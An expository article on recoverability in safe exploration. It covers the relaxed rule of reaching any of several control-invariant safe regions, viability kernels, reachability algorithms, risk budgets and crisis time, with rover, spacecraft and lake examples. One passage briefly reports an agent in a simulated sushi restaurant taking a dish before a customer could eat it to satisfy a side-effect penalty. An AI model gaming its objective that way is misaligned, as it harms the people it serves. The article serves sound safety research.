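# Recovery to any of several safe regions instead of a single home state

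## From returning home to reaching any safe region

Recoverability is a safety requirement for agents, such as robots and learning programs, whose mistakes can be permanent. The agent may do anything as long as it can still get back to safety. In the strict version, safety means one particular state, usually the agent's starting state. In a looser version, the designer names several regions, in any of which the agent could remain indefinitely, and the agent must stay able to reach at least one of them. Control engineers and machine-learning researchers both work on such rules, often under different names.

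### One home state

In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) defined the strict version precisely. One of their examples was a rover exploring Mars. They divided part of the surface into squares 20 metres on a side. The square the rover occupies is its *state*, and driving towards a neighbouring square is an *action*. The rover could climb slopes of up to 5 degrees but descend slopes of up to 45, so it could get stuck in many of the places it could drive into.

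A *Markov decision process* models such a situation mathematically. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions and a transition function, which gives the probability of each possible next state for every state and action. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action. In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error, each step also yields a numerical reward. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions, such as "drive east until the ground rises".

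The rover does not know the terrain in full, and it has to explore in order to learn it. Moldovan and Abbeel's rule concerns what happens if someone calls off the exploration at an unforeseen moment. An exploring policy $\pi_o$ is acceptable if

$$\exists\,\pi_r:\quad E_\beta\,E^{P}_{s_0,\pi_o}\Big[E^{P}_{S_T,\pi_r}[B_{s_0}]\Big]\;\ge\;\delta .$$

In the formula, $B_{s_0}$ equals 1 if the rover reaches the home state $s_0$ at least once, and 0 otherwise. $T$ is the recall time, $S_T$ is the rover's state at that time, and $\pi_r$ is a return policy that then takes over. The inner expectation is therefore the probability of getting home from $S_T$. The next expectation averages this probability over the states the rover may have reached by time $T$ by following the outbound policy $\pi_o$ from home. The true transition function $P$ is unknown, so the belief $\beta$ assigns a probability to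 each candidate for it, and $E_\beta$ averages over the candidates. The user picks the safety level $\delta$, say 0.98, and a policy that meets it is *δ-safe*. Moldovan and Abbeel model the recall as occurring with probability $1-\gamma$ at each step. With $\gamma = 0.999$, their setting for Mars, it occurs after about a thousand steps on average.

The return policy is chosen before averaging over the belief, so a single policy has to work for every terrain the rover thinks possible. Suppose the rover has descended into a canyon with two exits, one of them a trap, and cannot tell which is which until it has committed to one. A way home exists, but no policy finds it more than half the time. Averaging the terrains into one model beforehand would also hide dangers. If a slope is equally likely to be always climbable or never climbable, each attempt to climb it in the averaged model succeeds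 half the time, so a rover that keeps trying in that model eventually succeeds.

For $\delta$ below 1, safety depends on the whole policy, because risk accumulates. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani et al., 2026) describes a delivery robot whose short route leads through a crowd, with a 1% chance on each trip that someone destroys it. One such trip meets a safety level of 0.95. A policy of always taking the short route fails that level if the robot works for long, since its chance of surviving 69 trips is below one half. A list of safe and unsafe streets cannot distinguish the single trip from the policy of repeating it.

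### Ergodicity

Most exploration algorithms do without any such rule. They steer the agent towards states it has seldom visited, and their guarantees rest on an assumption called *ergodicity*, which in Moldovan and Abbeel's usage means that some policy leads from any state to any other:

$$\forall s,s'\;\;\exists\,\pi_r:\quad E_\beta\,E^{P}_{s,\pi_r}[B_{s'}]=1 .$$

If this holds, every policy is δ-safe for every δ, since the agent can undo any mistake given time. (The word also has a stricter textbook sense, which Baumann and colleagues quote: whichever fixed, deterministic policy the agent follows, it must end up circulating in one and the same kind of closed loop, a single "recurrent class" of states. Moldovan and Abbeel need only one suitable policy for each pair of states.)

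Physical systems rarely satisfy either definition. A crashed helicopter cannot take off and try again, and most machines would break long before visiting every state. Moldovan and Abbeel compare the careful explorer to a skier who stays out of a valley with no lift. They also explain that $\delta$ should usually be less than 1, because there is nearly always a very small chance that an unlucky sequence of events will wreck the system, and requiring certain return would rule out almost everything.

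### Harmless acts that the strict rule forbids

Suppose the rover landed on a plateau, and a 30-degree slope leads down to a broad sunlit plain. On the plain, the rover could charge its batteries and work for as long as it could on the plateau, but it could never climb back up. Once it is down, its probability of reaching home is zero, the same as if it had driven into a dark crater where its batteries would die, so the strict rule treats the two descents alike.

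The strict rule is tolerable if the agent can reach its objective and then return to the start. Moldovan and Abbeel stated this assumption in an earlier, shorter paper of the same title and expected it to hold in most interesting problems. Where it fails, a rover following the strict rule cannot reach its objective.

A learned version of the rule shows the same behaviour. In *Leave no Trace*, Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017) trained a task policy together with a reset policy that restores the starting conditions. Before each action, the method estimates how well the reset policy could recover afterwards, and if the estimate is too low, the reset policy takes over. One of their small gridworlds has two equally rewarding goals, only one of which the agent can leave. The reset policy kept the agent out of the other. That is the right outcome during training, because someone has to retrieve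 a stuck agent, but as a general safety rule it excludes an option that may be just as good.

The trouble gets worse when the state describes more than the agent's own position. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, point out that an agent which must always be able to return to its starting state cannot make an omelette, however large the reward, because it would have to break eggs. In another example, the agent pushes a box aside. It can push the box back, but it then stands on the other side of the box and cannot return to the exact starting state. Other people's actions can also make the starting state unreachable. In a simulated sushi restaurant, a penalty for losing the starting state led the agent to take a dish off the conveyor belt before a customer could eat it.

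Taken literally, the rule can forbid moving at all. In *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) model a spacecraft near a target with five state variables (two for relative position, two for relative velocity and one for remaining fuel). Because fuel can only decrease, the first thruster firing, however brief, makes the starting state permanently unreachable. Designers avoid this problem by loosening the definition of home. Eysenbach and colleagues, for example, rewarded the reset policy for their walking robots for getting the robot upright, which is already a region of states rather than a single state.

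### The relaxed rule

The relaxation makes that step explicit and allows more than one region. Let $K_1,\dots,K_m$ be the safe regions, and let $B_K$ equal 1 if the system reaches at least one of them, and 0 otherwise. The rule becomes

$$\exists\,\pi_r:\quad E_\beta\,E^{P}_{s_0,\pi_o}\Big[E^{P}_{S_T,\pi_r}[B_{K}]\Big]\;\ge\;\delta,\qquad K=K_1\cup K_2\cup\dots\cup K_m .$$

All the other symbols keep their meaning. The rule also requires that the system pass only through *acceptable states*, those in which nothing has yet gone wrong. A rover that falls off a cliff and comes to rest on the sunlit plain has not recovered. In the model, any failure sends the system to a failure state that it never leaves, so a system that has failed cannot reach a safe region.

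The relaxed rule applies the safety level to the probability of reaching at least one safe region, so a policy can satisfy it even when it is not likely enough to reach any single region. Suppose the weather determines which of two routes is open, so that the best return policy reaches the plateau with probability 0.6 and the plain with probability 0.4. Neither probability meets a safety level of 0.9, but the policy is certain to reach one of the two regions, so it satisfies the relaxed rule.

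Each $K_i$ must also be *control-invariant*, meaning that from every state in the set, some choice of actions keeps the system inside the set forever. Without this condition, a designer could declare all acceptable states to be one safe region, and every state short of disaster would count as recovered. Hobbs and colleagues give the standard example of a car two feet from a wall and travelling towards it at 100 miles per hour. The car has not hit anything, so its state is acceptable, but it would need about 100 metres to stop if it braked at 1 g.

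With the condition in place, reaching a region is enough for permanent safety, because the recovery policy brings the system to $K_i$ and a second policy keeps it there. Kittel, Koch and colleagues (2017), in *Operationalization of Topology of Sustainable Management to Estimate Qualitatively Different Regions*, state the same point as a containment. If the system can stay in the target, then the states that can reach the target acceptably are contained in the set of states from which the system can avoid failure forever. The argument still holds with several regions, because a union of control-invariant sets is control-invariant. An agent in $K_2$ follows the policy for staying in $K_2$. Moldovan and Abbeel's formula has no staying condition, since visiting $s_0$ once satisfies the formula. Their helicopter example meets the condition implicitly, because a landed helicopter stays landed.

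A system can move while staying in a safe region. Hobbs and colleagues derive two safe regions for their spacecraft. One consists of positions at rest ahead of or behind the target, and the other of closed orbits around the target that never come too near it. The spacecraft can remain in either with its engines off. A burn that makes it impossible to return to the starting state is therefore harmless, as long as enough fuel remains to reach one of the two regions.

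### Four sets in one landscape

The rover's state is acceptable whenever it is upright and has charge in its batteries. The safe regions are the plateau and the sunlit plain. The *recoverable set* consists of these two regions and the surrounding slopes and gullies from which the rover can drive to one or the other without tipping over or running out of charge. The *viability kernel* contains every state from which the rover can avoid failure forever. It includes a small sunny hollow that nobody has surveyed, behind a ridge the rover cannot cross. A rover in the hollow could survive indefinitely but could not reach the plateau or the plain, so the hollow is outside the recoverable set. The dark crater is outside both sets. A rover that has just rolled into it is upright and charged, so its state is acceptable, but it cannot climb out and its batteries will die.

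The four sets nest, each inside the next:

$$K_1\cup\dots\cup K_m\;\subseteq\;\text{recoverable set}\;\subseteq\;\text{viability kernel}\;\subseteq\;\text{acceptable states}.$$

The literature has several names for each of them, and "safe set" can mean almost any of the four.

| Term | Condition for a state to belong | Other names |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable states | The state violates no constraint now | Constraint set, allowable set (Hobbs and colleagues); desirable region (Kittel and colleagues) |
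| Safe region | The state lies in a control-invariant set of acceptable states, with a known policy for staying there | Backup set (Hobbs and colleagues) |
| Recoverable set | Some course of action reaches a safe region in finite time, through acceptable states only | Capture basin (Kittel and colleagues); safe backward image, for one fixed recovery policy (Hobbs and colleagues) |
| Viability kernel | Some course of action stays within the acceptable states forever | Manageable region (Kittel and colleagues) |

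The viability kernel is also the union of all control-invariant sets of acceptable states, and is itself the largest such set. *Ecosystem Viable Yields* (De Lara, Ocaña and colleagues, 2011) uses it to work out which catches of anchovy and hake off Peru the two stocks could sustain indefinitely. In simple cases the kernel has an explicit formula. A car that brakes at one unit of deceleration needs a distance of $v^2/2$ to stop from speed $v$, so at distance $d$ from the wall the kernel contains exactly the approach speeds with $v^2 \le 2d$.

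*A Learnable Safety Measure* (Heim, von Rohr, et al., 2019) gives a small example in which the two rules admit different states. A spaceship hovering above the ground can be in one of five states, and gravity grows stronger as it sinks. State 5 is a crash, and in state 4 a crash is unavoidable. In state 3, one thruster setting keeps the ship aloft forever, but it can never return to state 1 or 2. If state 1 is home, the strict rule excludes states 3 and 4. If the designer names state 3 as a second safe region, the relaxed rule admits state 3 but still excludes state 4.

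Heim and colleagues also note that the relaxed rule gains nothing over the strict one if every state in the viability kernel can reach every other, because one region inside the kernel then yields the same recoverable set as several. The relaxed rule allows more only when the system can move from one part of the kernel to another but not back.

The idea of returning to a set of states dates back to at least 2016, when *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* collected all the states that can get back to a given set by a path of safe states of any length. Recent work often counts only the states from which one particular recovery policy can return, which makes the collection smaller and easier to certify. In *Recoverability, Not Invariance* (2026), Berrueta, Ibrahim and colleagues certify a tube of states around a reference trajectory. A trusted controller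 converges back to the trajectory from anywhere in the tube, and any other controller may drive until the trusted one takes over. They tested the scheme on a full-size racing car in the rain. In *Recoverability policy editing for closed-loop safety in autonomous driving* (2026), the target is the set of states that an existing driving policy handles safely. The states outside it are divided into those already unsafe, those still safe but unable to return, and those able to return.

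### How hard the rule is to check

Moldovan and Abbeel proved that, under their rule, it is NP-hard to decide whether a δ-safe policy exists for a given home state, recall time and belief about the dynamics. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and nobody knows an efficient algorithm for any such problem.

Their proof turns a logic puzzle called 3SAT into a map. A 3SAT puzzle is a list of clauses, each containing three statements about true-or-false variables, and the task is to find truth values that make at least one statement in every clause true. The map has a state S at one end, the home state D at the other, and a row of three states for each clause in between. The agent can move on from one of these states only if the matching statement is true, and it believes all assignments of truth values are equally likely. A path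 from S to D is therefore possible exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

The agent on this map may always stay where it is, so one that never leaves D complies trivially. The construction therefore shows only that it is hard to decide whether a given outbound policy, "go to S and wait", has an adequate return policy. Under the relaxed rule, the same map shows that it is hard to decide whether any compliant policy exists. If the agent starts at S, D is the only safe region, and $\delta$ equals the probability of a single assignment, then a compliant policy exists exactly when the puzzle has a solution. A single region is a special case of several, so the general problem is NP-hard too.

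A later result, from *Robust Almost-Sure Reachability in Multi-Environment MDPs* (van der Vegt, Jansen and Junges, 2023), applies directly to several regions because its target is a set of states. The agent has a finite list of candidate models and needs one policy that reaches the target with probability 1 in all of them. Deciding whether such a policy exists is PSPACE-complete, and so at least as hard as any problem in NP. The policy may need memory that grows exponentially with the number of candidates. With only two candidates, the decision takes polynomial time. With one, when the designer knows the dynamics, it is enough to search the graph of states, treating the union of $K_1,\dots,K_m$ as a single target.

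## Working out which states can still reach a safe region

When the designer knows every possible outcome of each action, two short algorithms can find the viability kernel and the recoverable set. The first deletes states until only the kernel is left. The second starts from the safe regions and adds states until the recoverable set is complete.

### Deleting states and adding them

The deletion algorithm starts from all acceptable states. In each round it deletes every state that has no action certain to lead to a remaining state. Each deletion can strand other states, so the rounds continue until nothing changes. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, write one round as

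$$\mathcal K_{k+1}=\mathcal K_k\cap\mathrm{Pre}(\mathcal K_k),\qquad \mathrm{Pre}(\mathcal K)=\{s:\exists a,\ P(\mathcal K\mid s,a)=1\}.$$

Here $\mathcal K_0$ is the set of acceptable states, and $P(\mathcal K\mid s,a)$ is the probability that action $a$ takes the system from $s$ into $\mathcal K$. After $k$ rounds, the set contains exactly the states from which some policy is certain to avoid failure for the next $k$ steps. Every round but the last removes at least one state, so a system with finitely many states needs finitely many rounds. The remaining states form the viability kernel.

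The growth algorithm starts from the safe regions and adds every acceptable state that has an action certain to lead into the set so far:

$$R_0=K_1\cup\dots\cup K_m,\qquad R_{i+1}=R_i\cup\big(\mathcal K_0\cap\mathrm{Pre}(R_i)\big).$$

If the algorithm records the action that qualified each state to be added, the recorded actions form a recovery policy. From a state added in round $i$, the recorded action leads to a state added earlier, so the system reaches a safe region within $i$ steps.

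If the deletion algorithm stops early, it leaves a set that is too large, because some of its states survive the next $k$ steps and fail later. Stopping the growth algorithm early leaves a set that is too small, but every state in it is recoverable. Wang and Zhang point out that a wrongly deleted state is never restored and may cause others to be deleted, whereas a later round can still remove a wrongly kept one. In the growth algorithm, wrongly adding a state is the dangerous mistake, since the state is never removed and other states are added because of it.

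### A ten-state example

Suppose a rover has ten acceptable states (H, a, b, c, d, e, f, g, A and B) and one failure state (X). H is the landing site, A is a plateau and B is a sunlit plain. The rover can stay permanently in H, A or B, so each is a safe region.

| State | Available moves |
|---|---|
| H | stay, or drive to a |
| a | drive to H, b or e |
| b | drive to A or c |
| c | drive to B, d or f |
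| d | drive to X |
| e | slide down a slope, ending in A or B with probability one half each |
| f | drive to g |
| g | drive to f |
| A, B | stay |

The deletion algorithm removes d in its first round, because the only move from d leads to failure. That leaves state c with two of its three moves, so the second round removes nothing and nine states remain.

With H, A and B as one target, the growth algorithm adds a, b, c and e in its first round. It adds nothing in the second, because d leads to X, and f and g lead only to each other. Starting from a single region takes more rounds and gives smaller sets.

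| Calculation | States added or deleted, in order | Result | Number of states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recoverable to H alone | adds a | H, a | 2 |
| Recoverable to A alone | adds b, a, H | A, b, a, H | 4 |
| Recoverable to B alone | adds c, b, a, H | B, c, b, a, H | 5 |
| Union of those three sets | | H, a, b, c, A, B | 6 |
| Recoverable to H, A and B as one joint target | adds a, b, c and e together | H, a, b, c, e, A, B | 7 |
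| Viability kernel | deletes d | all except d | 9 |

State e accounts for the difference between six and seven. A rover at e is certain to end up in a safe region, but which one is random. The recoverable set for A excludes e because half the slides end in B, and the set for B excludes it because the other half end in A. Computing one set per region and then merging them therefore omits e. If the only move from a led to e, merging would omit a as well. Without chance or unknown disturbances, merging omits no states, because every course of action ends in one definite region.

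The kernel contains two more states, f and g. The rover can drive back and forth between them forever without failing, but it can never reach H, A or B from either one. The pair {f, g} is a control-invariant set that has not been named as a safe region. Naming it would increase the recoverable set to nine states.

At c, an agent that only has to stay inside the viability kernel may drive to f, from which it can never reach a safe region again, while an agent that must stay inside the recoverable set has to drive to B. Although c belongs to both sets, both agents must avoid d, so a designer needs a list of permitted actions for each state as well as the list of states.

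### When chance can send the agent back

Suppose soft sand makes the drive from b to A fail half the time, leaving the rover at b. The growth algorithm for A alone no longer adds b, because the drive might not enter the current set. Without b it cannot add a or H either, so the final set has one state instead of four. Yet a rover that keeps trying will get through, because the chance that it is still at b falls towards zero and is below one in a million after twenty attempts.

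To count such states, the algorithm needs a second loop around the first. Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Stochastic Explorer*, construct the set of states with guaranteed return as follows:

1. Take all acceptable states as candidates.
2. Starting from the target, keep adding any candidate that has an action with some chance of entering the set so far and no chance of leaving the candidates.
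3. When nothing more qualifies, make the resulting set the new list of candidates and go back to step 2. Stop when the list no longer shrinks.

With A as the only target and sand at b, the first pass adds b and e, then a, then H. State e qualifies because it has an even chance of reaching A, and its other outcome, B, is still a candidate. The first pass does not add B, so B is no longer a candidate in the second pass, and e is removed because it could lead there. State b stays because a failed attempt leaves the rover at b. The third pass changes nothing, and the result is again A, b, a and H.

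*Faster Algorithms for Markov Decision Processes with Low Treewidth* (2013) gives a short proof that this works. Every state in the final set has a move that may bring the system one step closer to the target, and no outcome of that move leaves the set. An agent that always makes such moves may move away from the target any number of times, but it can end up for good only in the target. From any state outside the set, every strategy misses the target with probability at least $\alpha^n$, where $n$ is the number of states and $\alpha$ is the smallest positive transition probability, according to *Bounds for Synchronizing Markov Decision Processes* (2022). The same paper writes the nested loops as one formula and shows that each loop settles within $n$ rounds.

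The nested algorithm needs to know which outcomes are possible, but not how likely they are, so a designer who knows that the wheels may slip, but not how often, can still run it. If some of the unknown probabilities might be zero, the calculation has to allow for the worst possible values. *Qualitative Analysis of $\omega$-Regular Objectives on Robust MDPs* (2025) treats the environment as an opponent that picks the probabilities from a permitted range. Its algorithm removes states in rounds, together with any action that could lead to a removed state, until every remaining state has some chance of reaching the target whatever the environment picks. Reaching the target is then certain from every remaining state.

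A rover that is certain to reach a safe region eventually may still take too long. If each attempt at b uses battery charge, the state should include the remaining charge. A rover with enough charge for twenty attempts then recovers with probability $1-2^{-20}$. Because this is less than 1, the nested algorithm excludes the rover's state. To include it, designers must accept some risk of failure.

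### Does safety belong to policies?

Once they do, an objection by Moldovan and Abbeel applies. They argue that safety is a property of policies and that no list of safe states or actions can capture it. In their example, two policies start in the same state with the same action and pass through the same second state. One then alternates between two actions and meets a safety level of 0.8. The other repeats a third action until it reaches, with probability 1, a state it cannot leave. The shared states and action are neither safe nor unsafe, since a safe policy and an unsafe one both use them.

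The objection does not apply when the safety level is 1 and the dynamics are known, because the policies that meet this level are exactly those that never take an action that might leave the recoverable set. An agent following such a policy is certain to recover whenever it is recalled. Under any other policy, the recall may come just after the agent leaves the set, when no recovery policy is certain to succeed.

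When the safety level is below 1, the objection applies, as with the delivery robot that could cut through the crowd once but not indefinitely. Suppose a shortcut has a 10% chance of wrecking the rover and the safety level is 0.8. The rover may take the shortcut twice, since $0.9^2=0.81$, but not three times, since $0.9^3=0.729$.

The answer is to put the remaining risk into the state. Let $\rho(s)$ be the smallest probability, under the best recovery policy, of failing to reach any safe region from $s$. The enlarged state is a pair $(s,q)$, where $q$ is the risk the agent may still run, and a pair is permitted when $q\ge\rho(s)$. To act, the agent chooses an action $a$ and allots a budget $q'(s')$ to each possible next state so that

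$$\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,q'(s')\le q\qquad\text{and}\qquad q'(s')\ge\rho(s')\ \text{ for every }s'.$$

Before the first trip, the rover's budget is 0.2. A wreck needs a budget of 1, so $0.1\times1+0.9\,q'\le0.2$, which leaves at most 0.111 if the rover survives. After the second trip it has at most 0.012, and the rule forbids a third because that would need at least 0.1. The average budget never rises, and the risk at the current state never exceeds the budget. The chance of failing to recover is therefore at most 0.2, whenever the rover is recalled.

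Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, built such a system for avoiding unsafe states, where $\rho(s)$ is the smallest probability of ever entering one from $s$. They proved that any policy that depends only on the current pair stays within the limit, and that the best of these policies earns only slightly less reward than the best safe policy. The gap shrinks as the estimate of $\rho$ improves. The agent may divide its budget unevenly, for instance by saving it for outcomes where taking a risk would bring more reward. With a budget of zero, the permitted pairs reduce to an ordinary set of states.

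Two earlier papers use the same device. *A Time Consistent Formulation of Risk Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control* (2015) adds a "risk-to-go" to the state, so optimal policies that seemed to depend on the whole history depend only on the current enlarged state. In *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021), the budget is the number of damaging events the agent may still suffer. If the budget starts at three, the enlarged system has four copies of every state, and the deletion algorithm runs on it unchanged.

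Whether a budget limits the expected cost or the cost of every run also affects which policies are allowed. *ProSh* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) gives a small problem with an expected-cost limit of 0.5. The best permitted policy picks each of two actions half the time and has an expected cost of exactly 0.5. An ordinary filter blocks the costly action altogether. A budget that every run must respect also blocks it, because the runs that include it exceed 0.5.

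So safety depends on the policy if the state records only where the agent is, but a set of enlarged states can express the same rule. This requires one more variable, usually continuous, and a reliable upper bound on $\rho$. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall warn that the standard iterative method underestimates the risk when it stops early, so they use variants that give an upper bound.

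### One recovery policy for every possible map

The budget does not help an agent that is unsure which model is true. In Moldovan and Abbeel's two-map example, the canyon with two exits, a designer who runs the growth algorithm on each map separately finds that the canyon floor is recoverable in both. The intersection of the two results therefore includes the floor, which is a mistake because the two recovery policies use different exits.

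The calculation must therefore require a single action to work on both maps. Neither exit does, so the canyon floor is not recoverable. The action may still lead to a different safe region on each map. If one exit led to the plateau on one map and to the plain on the other, taking it would be safe either way. The region reached would then depend on which map is correct, as it depends on chance at e, and again only a calculation with a joint target would count the state as recoverable.

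"Every map" means every map the agent has not yet ruled out. If the agent could see from below which exit was open, it could choose correctly, and the canyon floor would be recoverable. The state therefore has to include the list of maps still possible. Van der Vegt and colleagues use such an enlarged model and show that a policy certain to reach the target in it is also certain to do so in the original problem. The number of possible lists doubles with each additional map.

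*Multiple-Environment Markov Decision Processes* (Raskin and Sankur, 2014) studies the case of two models in detail. One motivating example is a medical treatment that can adapt to the patient's responses and must work for two populations that doctors cannot tell apart beforehand. In another example, an action has the same possible outcomes under both models but with different frequencies. By repeating the action and counting outcomes, the agent can make the chance of guessing the wrong model arbitrarily small, but never zero. A rover that could identify the soil only by counting wheel slips would therefore meet any safety level below 1, but not level 1.

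The memory such a strategy needs grows with $\frac{1}{\eta^2}\log\frac1\varepsilon$, where $\eta$ is the smallest nonzero difference between the models' probabilities and $\varepsilon$ is the permitted chance of failure. Halving the difference roughly quadruples the memory. With two models, Raskin and Sankur can decide in polynomial time whether the agent can reach the target with certainty, or with probability as close to 1 as desired. For a fixed probability such as 0.9, the problem is NP-hard even when the system's only loops are from a state directly back to itself.

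Moldovan and Abbeel avoid the hard problem by using a lower bound. They average all the models into one and subtract a penalty for every uncertain move. For a move that either always works or never does, the penalty is $2p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the believed probability that it works. For the slope that is equally likely to be always or never climbable, the averaged model alone puts the chance of getting home at 1 instead of 0.5. With the penalty, the estimated value $v$ satisfies $v=0.5+0.5v-0.5$, so $v=0$. This estimate is safe but too pessimistic, and half the penalty would give exactly 0.5. Moldovan and Abbeel also report that the penalty was twice as large as it needed to be in practice. Some correction was still needed, because on the Mars terrain, imposing a safety level of 0.98 on the plain average did as badly as exploring with no safety rule. To use the bound with several safe regions,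 the designer counts arrival in any of them as success.

### Continuous systems

Real vehicles have continuous positions and speeds. For such systems, Wang and Zhang prove that the deletion algorithm still converges to the viability kernel if the set of acceptable states is closed, the set of actions is closed and bounded, and small changes in state or action change the outcome probabilities only slightly. But it may need infinitely many rounds. Suppose a quantity $x$ doubles at every step, whatever action is taken, and its acceptable values lie between −1 and 1. After $k$ rounds, the algorithm has narrowed the set to values between $-2^{-k}$ and $2^{-k}$. The kernel contains only 0, so the algorithm never reaches it in a finite number of rounds.

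The usual remedy is to divide the states into a grid. *Bypassing the Simulation-to-reality Gap* (Evans, Betz and colleagues, 2022) computes the kernel this way for a one-tenth-scale racing car driving at a constant 2 metres per second. The state consists of two position variables and a heading. The paper divides each metre of track into 40 blocks in both directions, the headings into 41 segments and the steering range into 9 settings. Each square metre therefore has 65,600 states and about 590,000 combinations of state and steering to check in every round. Adding speed as a fourth variable with 41 values would make both figures 41 times as large.

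*Hamilton–Jacobi reachability* replaces the yes-or-no question for each state with a margin. Let $\ell(x)$ be positive or zero exactly when $x$ is acceptable, for example the distance to a wall. The value function

$$V(x)=\sup_{u}\ \inf_{t\ge0}\ \ell\big(x_u(t)\big)$$

looks at the worst margin along the whole future path $x_u(t)$ and takes the best that any control $u$ can achieve. If the best control attains this value, the viability kernel is the set where $V\ge0$. For a system with dynamics $\dot x=f(x,u)$, the function solves a Hamilton–Jacobi equation,

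$$\min\Big\{\ell(x)-V(x),\ \max_u\nabla V(x)\cdot f(x,u)\Big\}=0.$$

Either the margin is at its worst now, or the worst is still to come and the best action just keeps $V$ from falling.

For the car approaching a wall at speed $v$ from distance $d$, the margin is $\ell=d$ and the value is $V=d-v^2/2$, so the condition $V\ge0$ is the stopping-distance limit $v^2\le2d$. If the driver brakes at a rate $u$ below the maximum of 1, $V$ falls at the rate $v(1-u)$, so at $V=0$ the car can avoid hitting the wall only by braking fully.

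To find the recoverable set, the designer adds a function for the target. Let $k_i(x)$ be positive or zero exactly in the safe region $K_i$, and let $k=\max(k_1,\dots,k_m)$. Then

$$W(x)=\sup_u\ \sup_{t\ge0}\ \min\Big\{k\big(x_u(t)\big),\ \min_{0\le s\le t}\ell\big(x_u(s)\big)\Big\}$$

is positive wherever some control takes the system into the interior of a safe region with room to spare all the way. Additional regions change only the function $k$, so one calculation covers them all. If wind or another disturbance can push the system about, the calculation assumes the worst disturbance. Solving for each region separately can then miss states from which the wind decides where the system lands.

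The number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of variables. With 100 grid points for each variable, three variables need a million points, six need $10^{12}$, and the twelve of a typical drone model need $10^{24}$. Shinde and colleagues note that this "curse of dimensionality" restricts the classical method to systems with few variables. The method also needs an accurate model and bounds on the disturbances in advance, so a change in the terrain can require repeating the computation. Neural networks can approximate the value function in higher dimensions, but with errors near the boundary.

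Some methods avoid computing the set. For continuous spaces, Shinde and colleagues drop their return condition and check only that the states the agent may arrive in are acceptable. They acknowledge that this loses the guarantee that the agent can finish its task. The agent may then enter states like f and g, or even one like d.

In *Safe Value Functions* (2021), Massiani, Heim and colleagues instead subtract a penalty from the reward when the system fails. They prove that, for deterministic systems under mild conditions, some finite penalty makes every optimal policy avoid failure from anywhere in the viability kernel. Larger penalties also work, at least in theory. The minimum penalty needed often cannot be calculated, and the method produces a policy rather than a set that could be used to check another agent's actions.

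### Tolerating temporary violations

So far, a single unacceptable state has ruled out a path. That rule suits crashes, but it is too strict for violations that do harm for a while and then end. For such cases, *Scale of viability and minimal time of crisis* (Doyen and Saint-Pierre, 1997) proposed the *minimal time of crisis*, which is the shortest total time outside the acceptable states that any course of action can achieve from a given state. It is zero throughout the viability kernel and may be infinite elsewhere.

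Their main result is that adding one variable to a viability calculation yields the crisis time. The variable is an allowance of time, which runs down while the system is in an unacceptable state and must never become negative. The viability kernel of the enlarged system contains exactly the pairs of state and allowance in which the allowance is at least the crisis time. The allowance works the same way as the risk budget, with time in place of probability. In the ten-state example, suppose X were a dust storm that the rover could leave for B after one step. The deletion algorithm would then remove d with an allowance of zero and keep d with an allowance of one step.

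Martin (2004), in *The Cost of Restoration as a Way of Defining Resilience*, applied the idea to a lake polluted by phosphorus from farms. The state consists of the yearly input $L$ and the amount $P$ already in the water, which changes according to

$$\frac{dP}{dt}=L-bP+r\,\frac{P^q}{m^q+P^q}.$$

The lake loses a share $b$ of its phosphorus, while the sediment releases more as $P$ rises. The release levels off at $r$ and reaches half of that at $P=m$, and $q$ sets how abruptly it climbs. A regulator can change $L$ only gradually. A state is acceptable if the water is clear and the farms make a profit. Clear water means $P$ is at most 0.5 in Martin's calculation, and profit requires $L$ to be at least 0.1.

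The states fall into three zones. In the viability kernel, the regulator can keep the lake clear and the farms profitable throughout, so the crisis time is zero. In the second zone, the lake turns murky but recovers, so the crisis time is finite. In the third, nothing restores the lake within the 50 time units of the calculation. If the farmers will not accept any loss, the best policy is to cut the input as fast as possible to 0.1 and hold it there. If they will accept a temporary loss, cutting the input further for a time and then raising it again is better because it clears the lake sooner.

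Martin defines *resilience* as the inverse of the cost of restoration after the worst disturbance considered, here a sudden rise in phosphorus. Resilience is infinite if the disturbance leaves the system inside the viability kernel, and zero if it pushes the system to a state from which recovery is impossible. The same lake can be resilient to a small spill but not to a large one. Bene, Doyen and Gabay (2001) had earlier used crisis time to measure overfishing and identified irreversible cases in which the stock dies out.

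The route with the shortest crisis, meaning the least time in violation, may not give the quickest recovery. *A Mathematical Framework for Resilience* (2018) defines recovery time as the moment after which the system stays acceptable for good. A route that takes three days, all of them in violation, therefore has a shorter recovery time but a longer crisis than one that takes ten days with only one in violation. *Minimal time crisis versus minimum time to reach a viability kernel* compares the two goals for a population of predators and prey in which a manager controls predator deaths. Crisis time is also awkward to minimise, because the penalty jumps from zero to one at the edge of the acceptable states. *Second-order analysis for the time crisis problem* (2019) handles the jump by splitting the path where it crosses the edge and treating the pieces as one longer list of variables.

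*Extending the viability theory framework of resilience to uncertain dynamics* applies the account to random systems, again with a lake as the example. It calls a state robust if a system starting there has a high probability of staying acceptable for a long time. The *probability of resilience* is the highest probability, over all strategies, of reaching a robust state within a time limit. This is close to the probability in the relaxed rule, except that recovery has a deadline and the system may pass through unacceptable states on the way.

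## What makes a region safe enough to stop in

The growth algorithm takes the safe regions as given, so any mistake in them carries over into the recoverable set. In the ten-state example, H, A and B were safe by assumption. For a real machine, someone has to choose the regions and show that they are safe.

Engineers usually define a safe region by hand. They choose a situation in which the machine can come to no harm, such as standing on level ground with the brake on, specify which states belong to it, and choose a simple policy for staying there. Then they check that every state in the region is acceptable and that the policy keeps the machine there despite wind, slopes and other disturbances. The policy must also work with whatever sensors, motors and power remain after a fault, since a fault is often the reason for going to the region.

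### Staying safe without the camera

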